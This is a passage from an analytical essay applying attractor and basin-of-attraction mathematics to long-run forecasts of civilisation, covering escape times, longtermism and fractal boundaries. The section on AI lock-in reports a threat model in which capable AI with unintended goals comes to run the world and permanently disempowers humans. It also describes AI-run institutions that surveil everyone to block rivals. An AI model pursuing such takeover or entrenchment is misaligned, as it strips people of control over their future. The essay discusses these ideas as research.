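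Probabilities don't depend on the list in this way. As Roponen and Salo observe, an analyst can divide an outcome into parts without invalidating the probabilities experts have already given. If low violence has a probability of 0.3 and is divided into armed peace and disarmament, the probabilities of those two outcomes add up to 0.3.

### Width and depth

Homer-Dixon illustrates the model with a ball rolling over a landscape of valleys. A valley's width represents the number of scenarios in the basin, and its depth represents the total impact score. In the April 2026 version, he gives both numbers for three attractors.

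| Attractor | Width (scenarios) | Depth (total impact score) |
|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | 1,674,576 | 66 |
| Collapse | 688,451 | 103 |
| Hope | 51,733 | 85 |

The widest of the three basins is the shallowest, so anyone who reads probability from the landscape has to decide which measure to use.

*Deeper but smaller* (Zhang, Skardal and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper conflict in a physics model of 83 oscillators arranged in a ring. Each oscillator goes round a cycle like the hand of a clock and adjusts to its neighbours. In an ordered state, the hands either all point the same way or shift direction by the same angle from one oscillator to the next, making a whole number of full turns around the ring. Depth here means how fast the system recovers from a small disturbance.

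When the oscillators influenced each other only in pairs, fewer than 30% of the ordered states were stable, but every starting point led to one of those stable states. Zhang and colleagues then added influences among three oscillators at a time, which stabilised over 80% of the ordered states. But when these new influences were strong, hardly any of 100,000 random starting points reached an ordered state. The new influences had also created many disordered attractors, and disordered arrangements far outnumber ordered ones.

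Basin width and depth don't always conflict. *Moderate Higher-Order Interactions Enhance Stability While Preserving Basin Structure* (2025) reports that, within a range of moderate three-way influences, the ordered states become more stable while their basin shares stay almost the same. Width and depth are separate quantities, so an analyst can't work out one from the other.

The distance from an attractor to the nearest edge of its basin is also separate from the basin's size. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) measures this distance as the weakest push that moves a system out of its basin. If x follows dx/dt = x − x³ and the starting points are spread evenly from −2 to 98, 98% of them lead to the attractor at +1. Yet a downward push of slightly more than 1 from that attractor moves the system into the other basin.

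### Why valleys mislead in many dimensions

In a drawing of a valley, much of the basin lies close to the attractor, but when there are many variables, very little of it may be that close. For example, if a box in 83 dimensions contains a smaller box with sides 90% as long, the smaller box fills 0.9⁸³ of the larger one, or about 0.016%.

Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied the ring of 83 oscillators in which each one influences only its nearest neighbours. They pushed each ordered state in 1,000 random directions and recorded how far it could move before leaving its basin. Boxes of that size around all the attractors would fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. But the basins fill practically all of it, so nearly all of each basin lies further out, in long, thin extensions that Zhang and Strogatz compare to an octopus's tentacles.

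They also explain why such shapes should be common. If every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the state space in each direction, filling the space would take at least 2⁸³ attractors, or about 10²⁵. The ring has only 41, so at least some basins must extend across more than half the width of the space in some direction.

Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proves that a family of similar rings has basins of this shape. For 10,000 oscillators, his formulas put the nearest edge of the basin about 2.2 units from the fully synchronised state. In a typical direction, the system first leaves the basin about 52 units from that state, while a typical point in the basin is about 181 units away, so a drawing of a valley can't show all three distances.

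Tentacles depend on how the parts interact. According to *Rare but stable* (2026), they form on the ring because arrangements far from an attractor can settle into it through local changes. This does not happen in a model where every part responds to the average of all the others. On the ring, starting points far from an attractor are also fragile, and a small push sends half of them to a different attractor. Countries respond both to their neighbours and to global markets, so neither model is an obvious guide to the shape of a civilisation's basins.

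The Polycrisis Core Model has only 11 dimensions, but its largest basin also lies mostly far from its attractor, Deterioration. Only 33,888 scenarios differ from any given one in four or fewer descriptors, so at least 98% of the 1.8 million scenarios in the basin differ from Deterioration in five or more. At least 98% also differ that much from the present world, so the basin's size comes almost entirely from scenarios unlike our own.

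### When a share is informative

Basin share is closest to a probability when the analyst knows very little about the present state. Suppose x follows dx/dt = x − x³ and the best estimate of its present value is 0.5, with errors that follow a bell curve. The chance that the system ends at +1 is the chance that the true present value of x is above zero.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of ending at +1 |
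|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 52% |

The even spread from −2 to 2 gives 50%, which is close to the figure in the last row but far from those in the first two. Schultz and colleagues' definition allows for such differences by including a weighting that "encodes our knowledge" of which disturbances are likely.

Large shocks can have the same effect as ignorance. If a system at +1 receives a random push with a standard deviation of 0.5, it has a 2% chance of ending at −1. With a standard deviation of 3, the chance is 37%, and it approaches 50% as the shocks get larger. After a shock big enough to send the system anywhere in the state space, its previous attractor hardly matters, and the basin shares become good estimates of each outcome's probability.

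The choice of weighting also matters less if the basins alternate on a fine scale. Forecasters can give a coin an even chance of heads without knowing exactly how people toss coins, because tiny differences in the toss change the result. Suppose the range from −2 to 2 consisted of strips 0.01 wide that belonged alternately to two attractors. Measuring the basins in y = (x + 2)² instead of x would then change their shares only from 50% each to about 49.9% and 50.1%.

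Schultz and colleagues found something similar in a pendulum driven by an outside force. Rounding errors changed where individual runs ended, but changes in the share of runs reaching each outcome mostly stayed within the sampling error. In another system, where every part of one basin has pieces of the others arbitrarily close by, the estimated shares varied by up to 50% depending on how many digits the calculation used.

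Small models of civilisation usually have simpler boundaries, so this protection doesn't apply to them. In Chakraborty's model, for instance, the 40.5% share for AI domination would be a probability only if every grid point were equally likely to describe the present.

### From a share to a forecast

Homer-Dixon's finding that the present world leads to Deterioration is a better starting point for a forecast than any basin share. If his description of the present and the succession rule were both right, Deterioration would be certain unless people intervened, however small its basin was.

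The description of the present could be wrong, though. If the team has a 90% chance of choosing the right state for each of the 11 descriptors, independently, the whole description has only a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of being right. The team could allow for this by giving probabilities to nearby scenarios as well. The described scenario and those that differ from it in one or two descriptors total only 556, and under the same assumption they cover 91% of the probability. Adding up the probabilities of those that lead to each attractor would give a far more relevant number than a count of all 4.05 million.

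A forecast must also include uncertainty about the rule of change:

P(attractor) = Σ P(rule) × P(present state is in the attractor's basin, given that rule)

For example, if the Hope attractor exists under rules with a combined probability of 50%, and the present state has a 20% chance of being in its basin under those rules, the probability of reaching it is 10%. This holds only if no later shock, policy or invention moves the world to another basin, so a full forecast needs probabilities for those too. A forecast for a date such as 2040 also needs real durations.

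Cross-impact scores are a weak basis for the probabilities of the rules. In *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) point out that the scores only rank influences, but the method adds them as if the steps between them were equal. In their view, using succession to describe real change "conflates elicitation with identification", meaning that it confuses asking experts about causes with measuring them. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) still finds succession useful for exploring futures and testing plans against shocks, neither of which requires probabilities.

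Even a correct probability of reaching an attractor leaves out what happens on the way, which may be what people most want to know. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, examined a carbon-cycle model in which some trajectories pass through a near-desert state before plants recover. These trajectories count towards the good attractor's basin share, although civilisation would have collapsed on the way. Hellmann and colleagues instead measure the fraction of starting points from which the system never enters that state. In their model, this fraction can fall as people take more carbon from the land, while the good attractor's basin share stays the same.

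## How long can an attractor hold a civilisation?

In the equations so far, a system that reaches an attractor stays there because nothing disturbs it. Real societies keep suffering wars, epidemics and other shocks. An unlucky run of shocks can push a system across a basin boundary even when no single shock would be enough, so it matters how long an attractor is likely to hold.

### Leaving by chance

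Shocks enter the two-attractor equation with h = 0 as a random term:

dx = (x − x³) dt + σ dW

In each short time dt, the first part moves x as before. The second part adds a random push in either direction, typically of size σ√dt, so a larger σ (sigma) means stronger shocks. Near an attractor, x fluctuates with a standard deviation of about σ/2.

A system at +1 leaves when the pushes happen to carry it past the boundary at 0, against the pull of the attractor. If σ is small, the average time before it moves to the other attractor is approximately

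T = 4.44 · exp(0.5/σ²)

| σ | Typical fluctuation | Average stay (units of time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 13,000 |
| 0.125 | 0.0625 | 350 trillion |

Halving the shock size σ from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the average stay about 400 times longer. In one unit of time, the system undoes about 86% of a small disturbance. If a civilisation took a century to recover that much, the average stay would be 3,300 years in the first row and 1.3 million in the second. Nobody can measure σ for a civilisation well enough to choose between such figures. If the true σ were even 10% above an estimate of 0.25, the average stay would be 3,300 units, and if it were 10% below, the stay would be 87,000.

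The formula assumes many small shocks, but rare large ones can matter more. Suppose a catastrophe throws x straight from +1 to −1 once in 1,000 units of time on average. With σ = 0.25, the average stay falls from 13,000 units to about 930, and weakening the small shocks can raise it to at most 1,000.

If shocks are limited in size, a system can stay near one attractor permanently. Suppose outside events act only by changing h, and h always stays between −0.38 and 0.38. Both attractors exist throughout that range, and a system resting at one can never cross to the other, however long h keeps changing.

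### Where the system spends its time

When h is 0, the two attractors are equally hard to leave. When h is 0.2, the boundary is at −0.21, so 55% of starting points spread evenly from −2 to 2 lead to the upper attractor. But with σ = 0.25, the average stay is about 80 units at the lower attractor and 20 million at the upper one. Over many escapes, the fraction of time the system spends near the upper attractor is

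T_upper / (T_upper + T_lower)

which is over 99.999%. The starting point has no effect on this figure, and neither does the basin share.

Economists call an outcome stochastically stable if the system still spends a substantial part of its time there as mistakes or shocks become extremely rare. Two 1993 papers, one by Peyton Young and one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, used this idea to work out which conventions a population would follow in the long run if people sometimes made mistakes.

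For example, suppose ten traders choose between two currencies. A trader who uses A earns 2 for every user of A in the previous round, and a trader who uses B earns 1 for every user of B. In each round, every trader picks the currency that pays more, but has a 1% chance of picking the other by mistake. A pays more if at least four traders used it. If they all use B, four mistakes in the same round are enough to move everyone to A, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. Moving everyone back takes seven mistakes, which happens about once in 860 billion rounds. In the long run, the traders use A almost all the time.

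This long run may be too long to matter. Traders who start with B keep it for 500,000 rounds on average, so over any much shorter period the starting point predicts their behaviour better than escape rates do. Escape rates would determine how a civilisation's time is divided between attractors only if it survived many escapes while the rule of change stayed the same. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether people like an outcome, so a tyranny that is hard to overthrow would take up more of history than a democracy that is easy to subvert.

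### How an early difference fades

Repeated escapes also limit what anyone can achieve by putting the world in a better condition now. Take the earlier example of two conditions with a 1% chance per century of switching either way, and call one good and the other bad. Compare a world that starts in the good condition with one that starts in the bad. After n centuries, the difference between their chances of being in the good condition is

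(1 − 2 × 0.01)ⁿ = 0.98ⁿ

Suppose a civilisation starts in one of two attractors and, each century, has a 1% chance of switching from whichever one it is in to the other. The difference between its chances of being in the first attractor and in the second halves every 34 centuries. Those chances are 75% and 25% after 34 centuries, and 50.05% and 49.95% after 340. If the chance of switching is 0.001% per century, the difference halves only every 35,000 centuries, or 3.5 million years.

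Summed over all centuries, the difference is 1/0.02 = 50. So even in an endless future, a good start adds only 50 centuries in the good condition on average. With the lower rate of switching, it adds 50,000.

The starting condition has a lasting effect only if both the good and the bad condition are hard to leave. If a is the chance per century of leaving the good condition and b the chance of leaving the bad one, starting in the good condition rather than the bad one raises the probability of being in the good condition after n centuries by (1 − a − b)ⁿ. With a = 0 and b = 1%, the good condition lasts for ever, but this difference still halves every 69 centuries, because a world that started in the bad condition is likely to become good eventually.

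Uncertainty about the rates makes the expected difference fade more slowly. If the chance of switching is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% per century, the expected difference after 1,000 centuries is 49%. Nearly all of it comes from the 0.001% case. Using the average rate of about 0.5% would give only 0.004%.

### What a lasting difference is worth

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines whether this kind of fading defeats longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on their actions' effects on the very long-run future. He considers attempts to put the world in a state S when it would otherwise be in another state, ¬S. The value of these attempts depends on how much better S is than ¬S, how much people can change the probability of S, and how long each state lasts.

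In his model, an event cancels the attempt if the world is in the same state afterwards whether or not the attempt succeeded. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt).

In Tarsney's example, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation, and a $1 million grant is spent on reducing the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. The benefit would end if a later catastrophe struck, or once a new civilisation would have arisen had humanity vanished. He compares the grant with spending the same sum on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. He leaves out the grant's benefits in the first 1,000 years.

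If humanity never leaves the solar system, the expected benefit is

pv(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Here p is the increase in the chance of S, v is the value of civilisation per year, and T is how long civilisation could last. Tarsney sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, and T at 500 million years. The grant then does more good than the health programme only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event in about 83 million years. He regards this limit as extremely demanding, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it.

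The threshold is much easier to meet if humanity settles other stars. Tarsney assumes that settlement begins in 1,000 years, spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and supports 300 million people per star. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so the benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴ for much of the range of r. Within that range, cutting r to a tenth makes the grant 10,000 times as valuable. With these assumptions, the grant is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about one cancelling event every 7,400 years.

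Both thresholds depend heavily on p, which Tarsney deliberately set low. He assumed that all of humanity's labour for 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. If p is instead 10⁻¹⁰ and civilisation on Earth becomes 100 times as valuable, the Earth-bound threshold rises by a factor of 500,000, to about 0.006 a year, or one event in 170 years. There is little evidence for either assumption.

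Tarsney therefore prefers to spread probability over many values. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million per year, the grant is already expected to do at least 47 times as much good as the health programme. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives the challenge for people who accept decisions based on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but may fail for those who don't. He also suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions.

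### Weak and neutral attractors

In a draft of the paper, Tarsney (2020) described the problem in terms of attractors. Attractors are weak if cancelling events are frequent, and neutral if they last but have much the same expected value. The published version drops these terms but keeps both ideas. MichaelA (2021), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, quotes the passage on neutral attractors, in which Tarsney suggests that perhaps the existence of a large interstellar civilisation is an attractor but its having good institutions is not. Such a civilisation might move between good and bad conditions, leaving its expected value close to zero. MichaelA points out that this requires the bad conditions to be worse than non-existence, because an average of high and low positive values is still positive.

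Tarsney replies that an average of zero would require the good and the bad to cancel almost exactly, which would be an odd coincidence. This is a good argument against a zero average, but it doesn't show that the average is positive. If civilisation spends 60% of its time in a condition worth +1 a year and 40% in one worth −2, its average value is −0.2 a year, and keeping it alive does lasting harm.

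Tarsney also thinks that reforms of institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, or more likely to happen later anyway, so efforts to prevent extinction may have more lasting effects. MichaelA agrees that survival and extinction are stronger attractors than good and bad ways of surviving. In the comments on MichaelA's post, jackmalde objects that Tarsney hardly argues for his claim and doesn't address the reasons for expecting a world government to last.

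### Does drift have to end?

A civilisation that moves between temporary conditions will eventually enter a permanent one if its chance of doing so is the same in every century. In the same way, a constant risk per cycle would eventually end Bostrom's recurrent collapse.

The conclusion can fail if the chance of capture falls over time. Suppose that it is 1/n² in century n, starting from n = 2. The chance of never being captured is

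(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2

If the chance of capture in century n is 1/n², starting with the second century, the chance of still being free after century N is (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches one half. A capture chance of 1/n also falls over time, but the chance of still being free is then 1/N, which goes to zero. The argument therefore needs a claim about how quickly the danger of capture declines. A civilisation might reduce that danger fast enough by learning from each narrow escape, but not if it kept inventing new ways to trap itself.

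The argument also needs a permanent condition. A condition with even a one-in-a-million chance per century of ending would eventually end, and the drift would resume. Extinction is the most obvious candidate, but William MacAskill questions even that in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases.

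Even if the world is certain to end up in some permanent state, the rates determine which one is more likely. If the chance per century is 0.1% for extinction and 0.01% for a permanent good order, the probability that the world ends in extinction is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. The good order would be just as permanent, but the world is less likely to reach it first.

### How AI could make a condition last

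In the past, change has come partly from the deaths of rulers, the different values of their successors and attacks by rivals. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes of change and let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. This would be lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. They do not claim that lock-in is likely to happen.

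Their argument has three steps:

1. People store the values in AI systems or digital copies of human minds. A written constitution leaves room for interpretation, but a stored mind can give its opinion on cases its makers never imagined.
2. AI systems that share the values do all the institution's work. Learning on the job might change their values, so the institution restarts an original copy for important decisions, resets its routine workers often and takes majority votes among copies with different experiences.
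3. The institution becomes strong enough to prevent disruption. It keeps backups around the world, has energy sources that would still work if dust blocked the sun, and watches everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival power.

In the equation with shocks, the first two steps reduce σ and the third limits the largest shocks. Such a limit can make a long stay permanent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that powerful aliens or running out of usable energy could still end the institution.

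In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden estimated how much copying would preserve a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day. With one copy, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. If a computer keeps three copies and resets each bit to the majority value every day, the data would still pick up a million or more errors. With five copies, the petabyte has a 99.99% chance of staying intact. To guard against local accidents, he added stores at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failure per day and replaced within a day. There is a 99.96% chance that the five stores would never all fail on the same day.

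These figures assume that the sites fail independently. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that a single event destroys all five sites, we would expect about 1,000 such events in a billion years, and the data would almost certainly be lost. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy all the sites at once. The institution therefore still needs its power even if it copies the data, and its prospects over a billion years depend mostly on the third step.

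### Errors that copies share

Wei Dai, a commenter in the same discussion, raised a harder problem. A civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible could still end up producing something else. One of its AI systems might find a convincing but wrong argument for a more efficient way to produce pleasure. If all its AI systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes the argument convincing, every copy will approve the change, even though the civilisation's stored values are intact.

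Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If five copies each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, the majority accepts it 0.9% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority accepts it 10% of the time, as a single copy would.

Finnveden replied that an institution could give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and forbid anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea. He also expected competent and open-minded civilisations to find their mistakes eventually. Dai doubted that technology and philosophy could be separated, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He added that how much lock-in would sacrifice matters more than whether it is feasible, because few people would have reason to choose it if the only reliable method gave up 99% of what the future could be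 worth.

Another commenter, Philip Trammell, argued that Finnveden's scheme, which stores every bit 25 times, could put a cautious civilisation at a disadvantage against one that accepts some drift. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need this protection. That is a good answer on storage, but the ban on philosophy would be harder to limit in this way, and it could keep the institution from making useful discoveries.

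Open-ended reflection might also leave fewer outcomes to lock in. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions willing to rethink their values might all reach similar conclusions. Institutions that keep reflecting would then share one attractor, while those that refuse to could end up in any of many lasting conditions.

The scheme requires people to give AI systems the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues describe this problem as unsolved, but expect a solution to be possible with enough time and effort. They warn that if people build ever more capable AI without one, the likely result is a world run by AI systems with goals nobody wanted, rather than a continuation of today's politics. Humans' loss of power could be permanent, but such a world could still be unstable in other ways, because the AI systems might compete with one another or fail to preserve their own goals.

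### From a decade in power to a million years

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill argues that events within present lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely lasting effects. Rulers might no longer age, and they could design successors and citizens who share their values. People could also alter their own minds so that certain beliefs never changed. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

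MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives this as his own view, without a calculation. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If events move the odds to 79–21 in either direction, the variance falls by a third, to about 0.167, but much is still undecided.

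He also describes how a government could turn short-lived power into permanent control, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government secures its position for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. If each stage has a 5% chance of failure, the government needs to get through 17 stages to last over a million years, and it has a 42% chance of doing so. If it instead had a 5% chance of failure every decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.6%.

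By the same reasoning as for drift, the first government would still fall eventually unless its risk of failure shrank fast enough from stage to stage.

MacAskill's historical examples, which include Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, Stalin's purges and the Khmer Rouge, show that rulers try to entrench themselves. They are much weaker evidence that each success makes the next easier, since Stalin's personal rule ended with his death and the Khmer Rouge lost power within four years. MacAskill answers that these regimes lacked the technology he describes. That may be true, but then the claim about doubling rests on expectations about AI and not on any past case. Jedlička's objection to gradual disempowerment also applies here, because people who expect to be ruled permanently have a strong reason to resist before it begins.

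New technology may also produce larger shocks. Tarsney points out that the existential risks that cause most concern today were mostly unimaginable a century ago and came from humanity's own growing capabilities. If advanced technology doubled both the pull back towards an attractor and the size of the shocks (from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.5), the average stay would fall from 13,000 units of time to about 120. This is because the formula squares the size of the shocks but not the strength of the pull.

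## Can we tell which basin the world is in, and can it be moved?

To tell which attractor the world is heading for, an analyst must measure its present state and use a rule of change to work out where that state leads, and either step can go wrong. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, a measurement error of up to 0.01 can change the predicted attractor only if x is within 0.01 of the boundary at zero. This is true of 0.5% of starting points spread evenly from −2 to 2. Halving the error halves that share, but better measurement helps much less with some other boundaries.

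### When better measurement barely helps

In 1983, Celso Grebogi, Steven McDonald, Edward Ott and James Yorke studied fractal basin boundaries, which have fine structure however closely one looks. If ε is the measurement error, the share of starting points with an uncertain destination falls in proportion to

ε^α

as ε shrinks. The uncertainty exponent, α, is 1 for a smooth boundary and less than 1 for a fractal one.

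*Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) includes an example that can be worked out by hand. It starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and removes the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Each removed stretch belongs to one basin or another, and the points that are never removed form the boundary. After n rounds, the remaining pieces are each (1/3)ⁿ long and together fill (2/3)ⁿ of the line. Someone who can measure only to within (1/3)ⁿ cannot tell which basin a point in those pieces leads to. Tripling the precision therefore shrinks the uncertain part of the line by only a third, so α is 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.369.

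| Boundary | α | Precision needed to halve the uncertain share | Precision needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Repeated thirds | 0.369 | 6.5 times | 510 times |
| Model of coupled neurons | 0.18 | 49 times | 400,000 times |
| Example with α = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Hénon map | 0.07 | 21,000 times | 250 trillion times |

The neuron figures follow from an exponent in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025). The figures for the Hénon map, a simple system that mathematicians use to study chaos, follow from an exponent in *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024). In the extreme case where α is zero, no gain in precision helps. Basin shares don't reveal any of this, because two basins can keep the same sizes while the boundary between them changes from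 smooth to fractal, as *Basin entropy* (2016) points out.

These examples come from mathematics and models of neurons, and they don't show that civilisation has such boundaries. A model whose variables change continuously under a fixed rule needs at least three variables to have such a boundary, and even then it may not have one.

An analyst can still estimate probabilities when the boundary is fractal. If the analyst can't tell which basin the present state is in, but 70% of the states compatible with the measurements lead to one attractor, 70% is a reasonable forecast for that attractor. This works only if the analyst is using the right rule of change.

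### Small errors in the equations

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a slight error in a model's equations can make its probabilities worse than useless. Their example is an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that the value in the next week will be

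4r(1 − r)

but the true value is

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two formulas never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. If r starts at 0.3, the forecaster's value after four weeks is 0.022 and the true value is 0.025. After ten weeks they are 0.04 and 0.35.

The forecaster knows that the starting value is uncertain, so Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearby starting values through each formula and compared the resulting probabilities. These agreed well after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight. When they repeated this with 2,048 randomly chosen sets of starting values, the forecaster's probabilities after eight weeks were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were as badly wrong as in the first run.

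Even the four-week forecasts were costly to rely on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that used them to set odds on the number of fish. Nine gamblers, who knew no more than the casino did, bet against it. In the first run, seven of the nine increased their money at least tenfold over 2,500 rounds. When Frigg and colleagues gave each of 2,048 casinos £1 million, most went bust within a few rounds and none lasted more than about 40.

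Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting point grow. A forecaster can deal with the butterfly effect by giving probabilities, but Frigg and colleagues see no comparable remedy for errors in the equations. They think averaging over many models does not solve the problem, because nobody can list all possible models or weight them without being arbitrary.

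Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the problem is general. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its trajectories only slightly. Mathematicians have proved that this is typical of systems with two variables that change continuously, but not of systems in general. Frigg and colleagues therefore want anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model to show that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge knowing of no rigorous proof that probabilities from slightly different equations must diverge.

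Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that most of these claims are overstated and that the analogy with climate models is weak. They argue that climate scientists usually project how long-run averages respond to an outside influence such as greenhouse gases. Unlike weather forecasts, these projections are not meant to depend on the exact starting state.

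Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, criticize the mathematics. If a system is structurally stable, every sufficiently similar system is guaranteed to behave in almost the same way. One exception among the similar systems breaks the guarantee, even if all the others make nearly perfect predictions and the exception is only slightly off. The lack of a guarantee is therefore no evidence that errors will be large. They note that our models of the solar system predict very well without it.

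They also deny that the two fish formulas are similar. Frigg and colleagues measure similarity by the largest difference after one step. Nabergall and colleagues prove that a modeller can add any bounded function to a formula and still pass this test, provided the function is multiplied by a small enough number. It is therefore unsurprising that some "similar" formulas give very different forecasts. The fish pond cannot show whether the mistakes scientists actually make are of this kind, which is the important question.

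This is a strong reply to the claim that the problem is general. It leaves the narrower worry that a forecaster who doesn't know how a model is wrong can't tell which of its forecasts to trust. Nabergall and colleagues accept that climate modelling has many possible sources of error. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and restate their argument as it applies to structurally unstable models.

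The problem affects claims about attractors less than forecasts for a given week. In the fish pond, the two sets of probabilities look alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, when the starting point no longer matters. Frigg and colleagues warn that this need not happen elsewhere, and that systems such as the climate have no fixed long-run pattern. But some general features, such as the range within which the number of fish varies, can survive an error in the equations.

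In the two-attractor equation, a small error in h matters more when h is near 0.385, where the lower attractor disappears, than when h is near 0. If h is 0, an error of 0.01 moves the basin boundary by about 0.01 and changes the forecast only for starting points in that gap. If h is 0.38, the same error can take it past 0.385. The equation is not chaotic, which fits the point in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (2021) that small errors can mislead a modeller without anything resembling chaos.

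Models of civilisation have a more basic problem, because their errors are unlikely to be small. In the model of carbon, output and renewable knowledge, for instance, doubling one assumed cost removes an attractor.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A rule of change that holds today can also fail later. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used this point to argue against predicting history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that no one can predict discoveries by scientific methods, because anyone who could state a future discovery now would already have made it. He concluded that no one can predict history to the extent that it depends on those discoveries.

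The argument is strongest against predictions of what a discovery will contain. People can sometimes predict that a discovery will come, or what it will do, without knowing how it will work. An engineer may reasonably expect batteries to get cheaper because they have for decades, without being able to describe the next improvement. But such predictions work best for steady progress in a known direction. The discoveries that matter most for attractors add a variable or remove a limit, as nuclear weapons did, and past trends give little warning of them.

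Popper accepted that social scientists can still make conditional predictions, such as that a shortage will follow if a government holds a price too low. Similarly, an analyst can say that a certain attractor exists as long as a given rule holds. How long this prediction stays useful depends on how often discoveries change the rule. If the rule has a 1% chance of changing each year, it has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 500.

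A claim about the very long run has to hold whatever people discover, and some claims do. For example, if humans died out, no later human invention could bring them back, and no technology can get around a limit set by the laws of physics. Bostrom's conjecture that continued research will eventually produce every important basic capability also avoids predicting particular discoveries, although it could be false for other reasons. But the claim that a world government would last forever because surveillance can defeat any revolt assumes that no one will invent a way to evade surveillance. Its defenders need to explain why the government could prevent or control such inventions.

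### Warnings from slow recovery

Some researchers try to detect an approaching tipping point from observations, without knowing the system's equations. They mainly look for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as its attractor comes close to disappearing.

In the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + h, a small disturbance near an attractor shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, where x is the position of the attractor. With weak random shocks of size σ, the system fluctuates with a standard deviation of σ divided by the square root of twice that rate. At the lower attractor, this gives

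| h | Recovery rate | Time to undo half of a disturbance | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.5σ |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 0.6σ |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 1.6σ |

The recovery rate falls to zero when h reaches 0.385. As recovery slows, disturbances last longer, so successive measurements become more alike. The correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 when h is 0 to 0.83 when h is 0.38. An observer who sees larger fluctuations and a higher correlation can therefore suspect that a tipping point is near, even without knowing h.

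The method has worked in a real lake. In an experiment published in 2017, the ecologist Michael Pace and colleagues slowly fertilised a lake to cause an algal bloom, and stopped when measures of this kind crossed limits set in advance. The algae soon declined to about the level in an unfertilised lake nearby. A large bloom developed in another lake where the team kept adding fertiliser.

That team knew which change it was causing and what to measure. The signals are much less reliable when researchers look for them in existing records. Sarah Burthe and colleagues (2016) searched 126 long-term records of species in seas, lakes and rivers for sudden turning points and for increases in variance that might warn of them. About one in seven warnings came with a turning point, and about one in five turning points had a warning. The test is somewhat unfair to the theory, since a sudden change in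 a population need not mean that an attractor disappeared. But someone watching a society would have the same difficulty telling which kind of change was coming.

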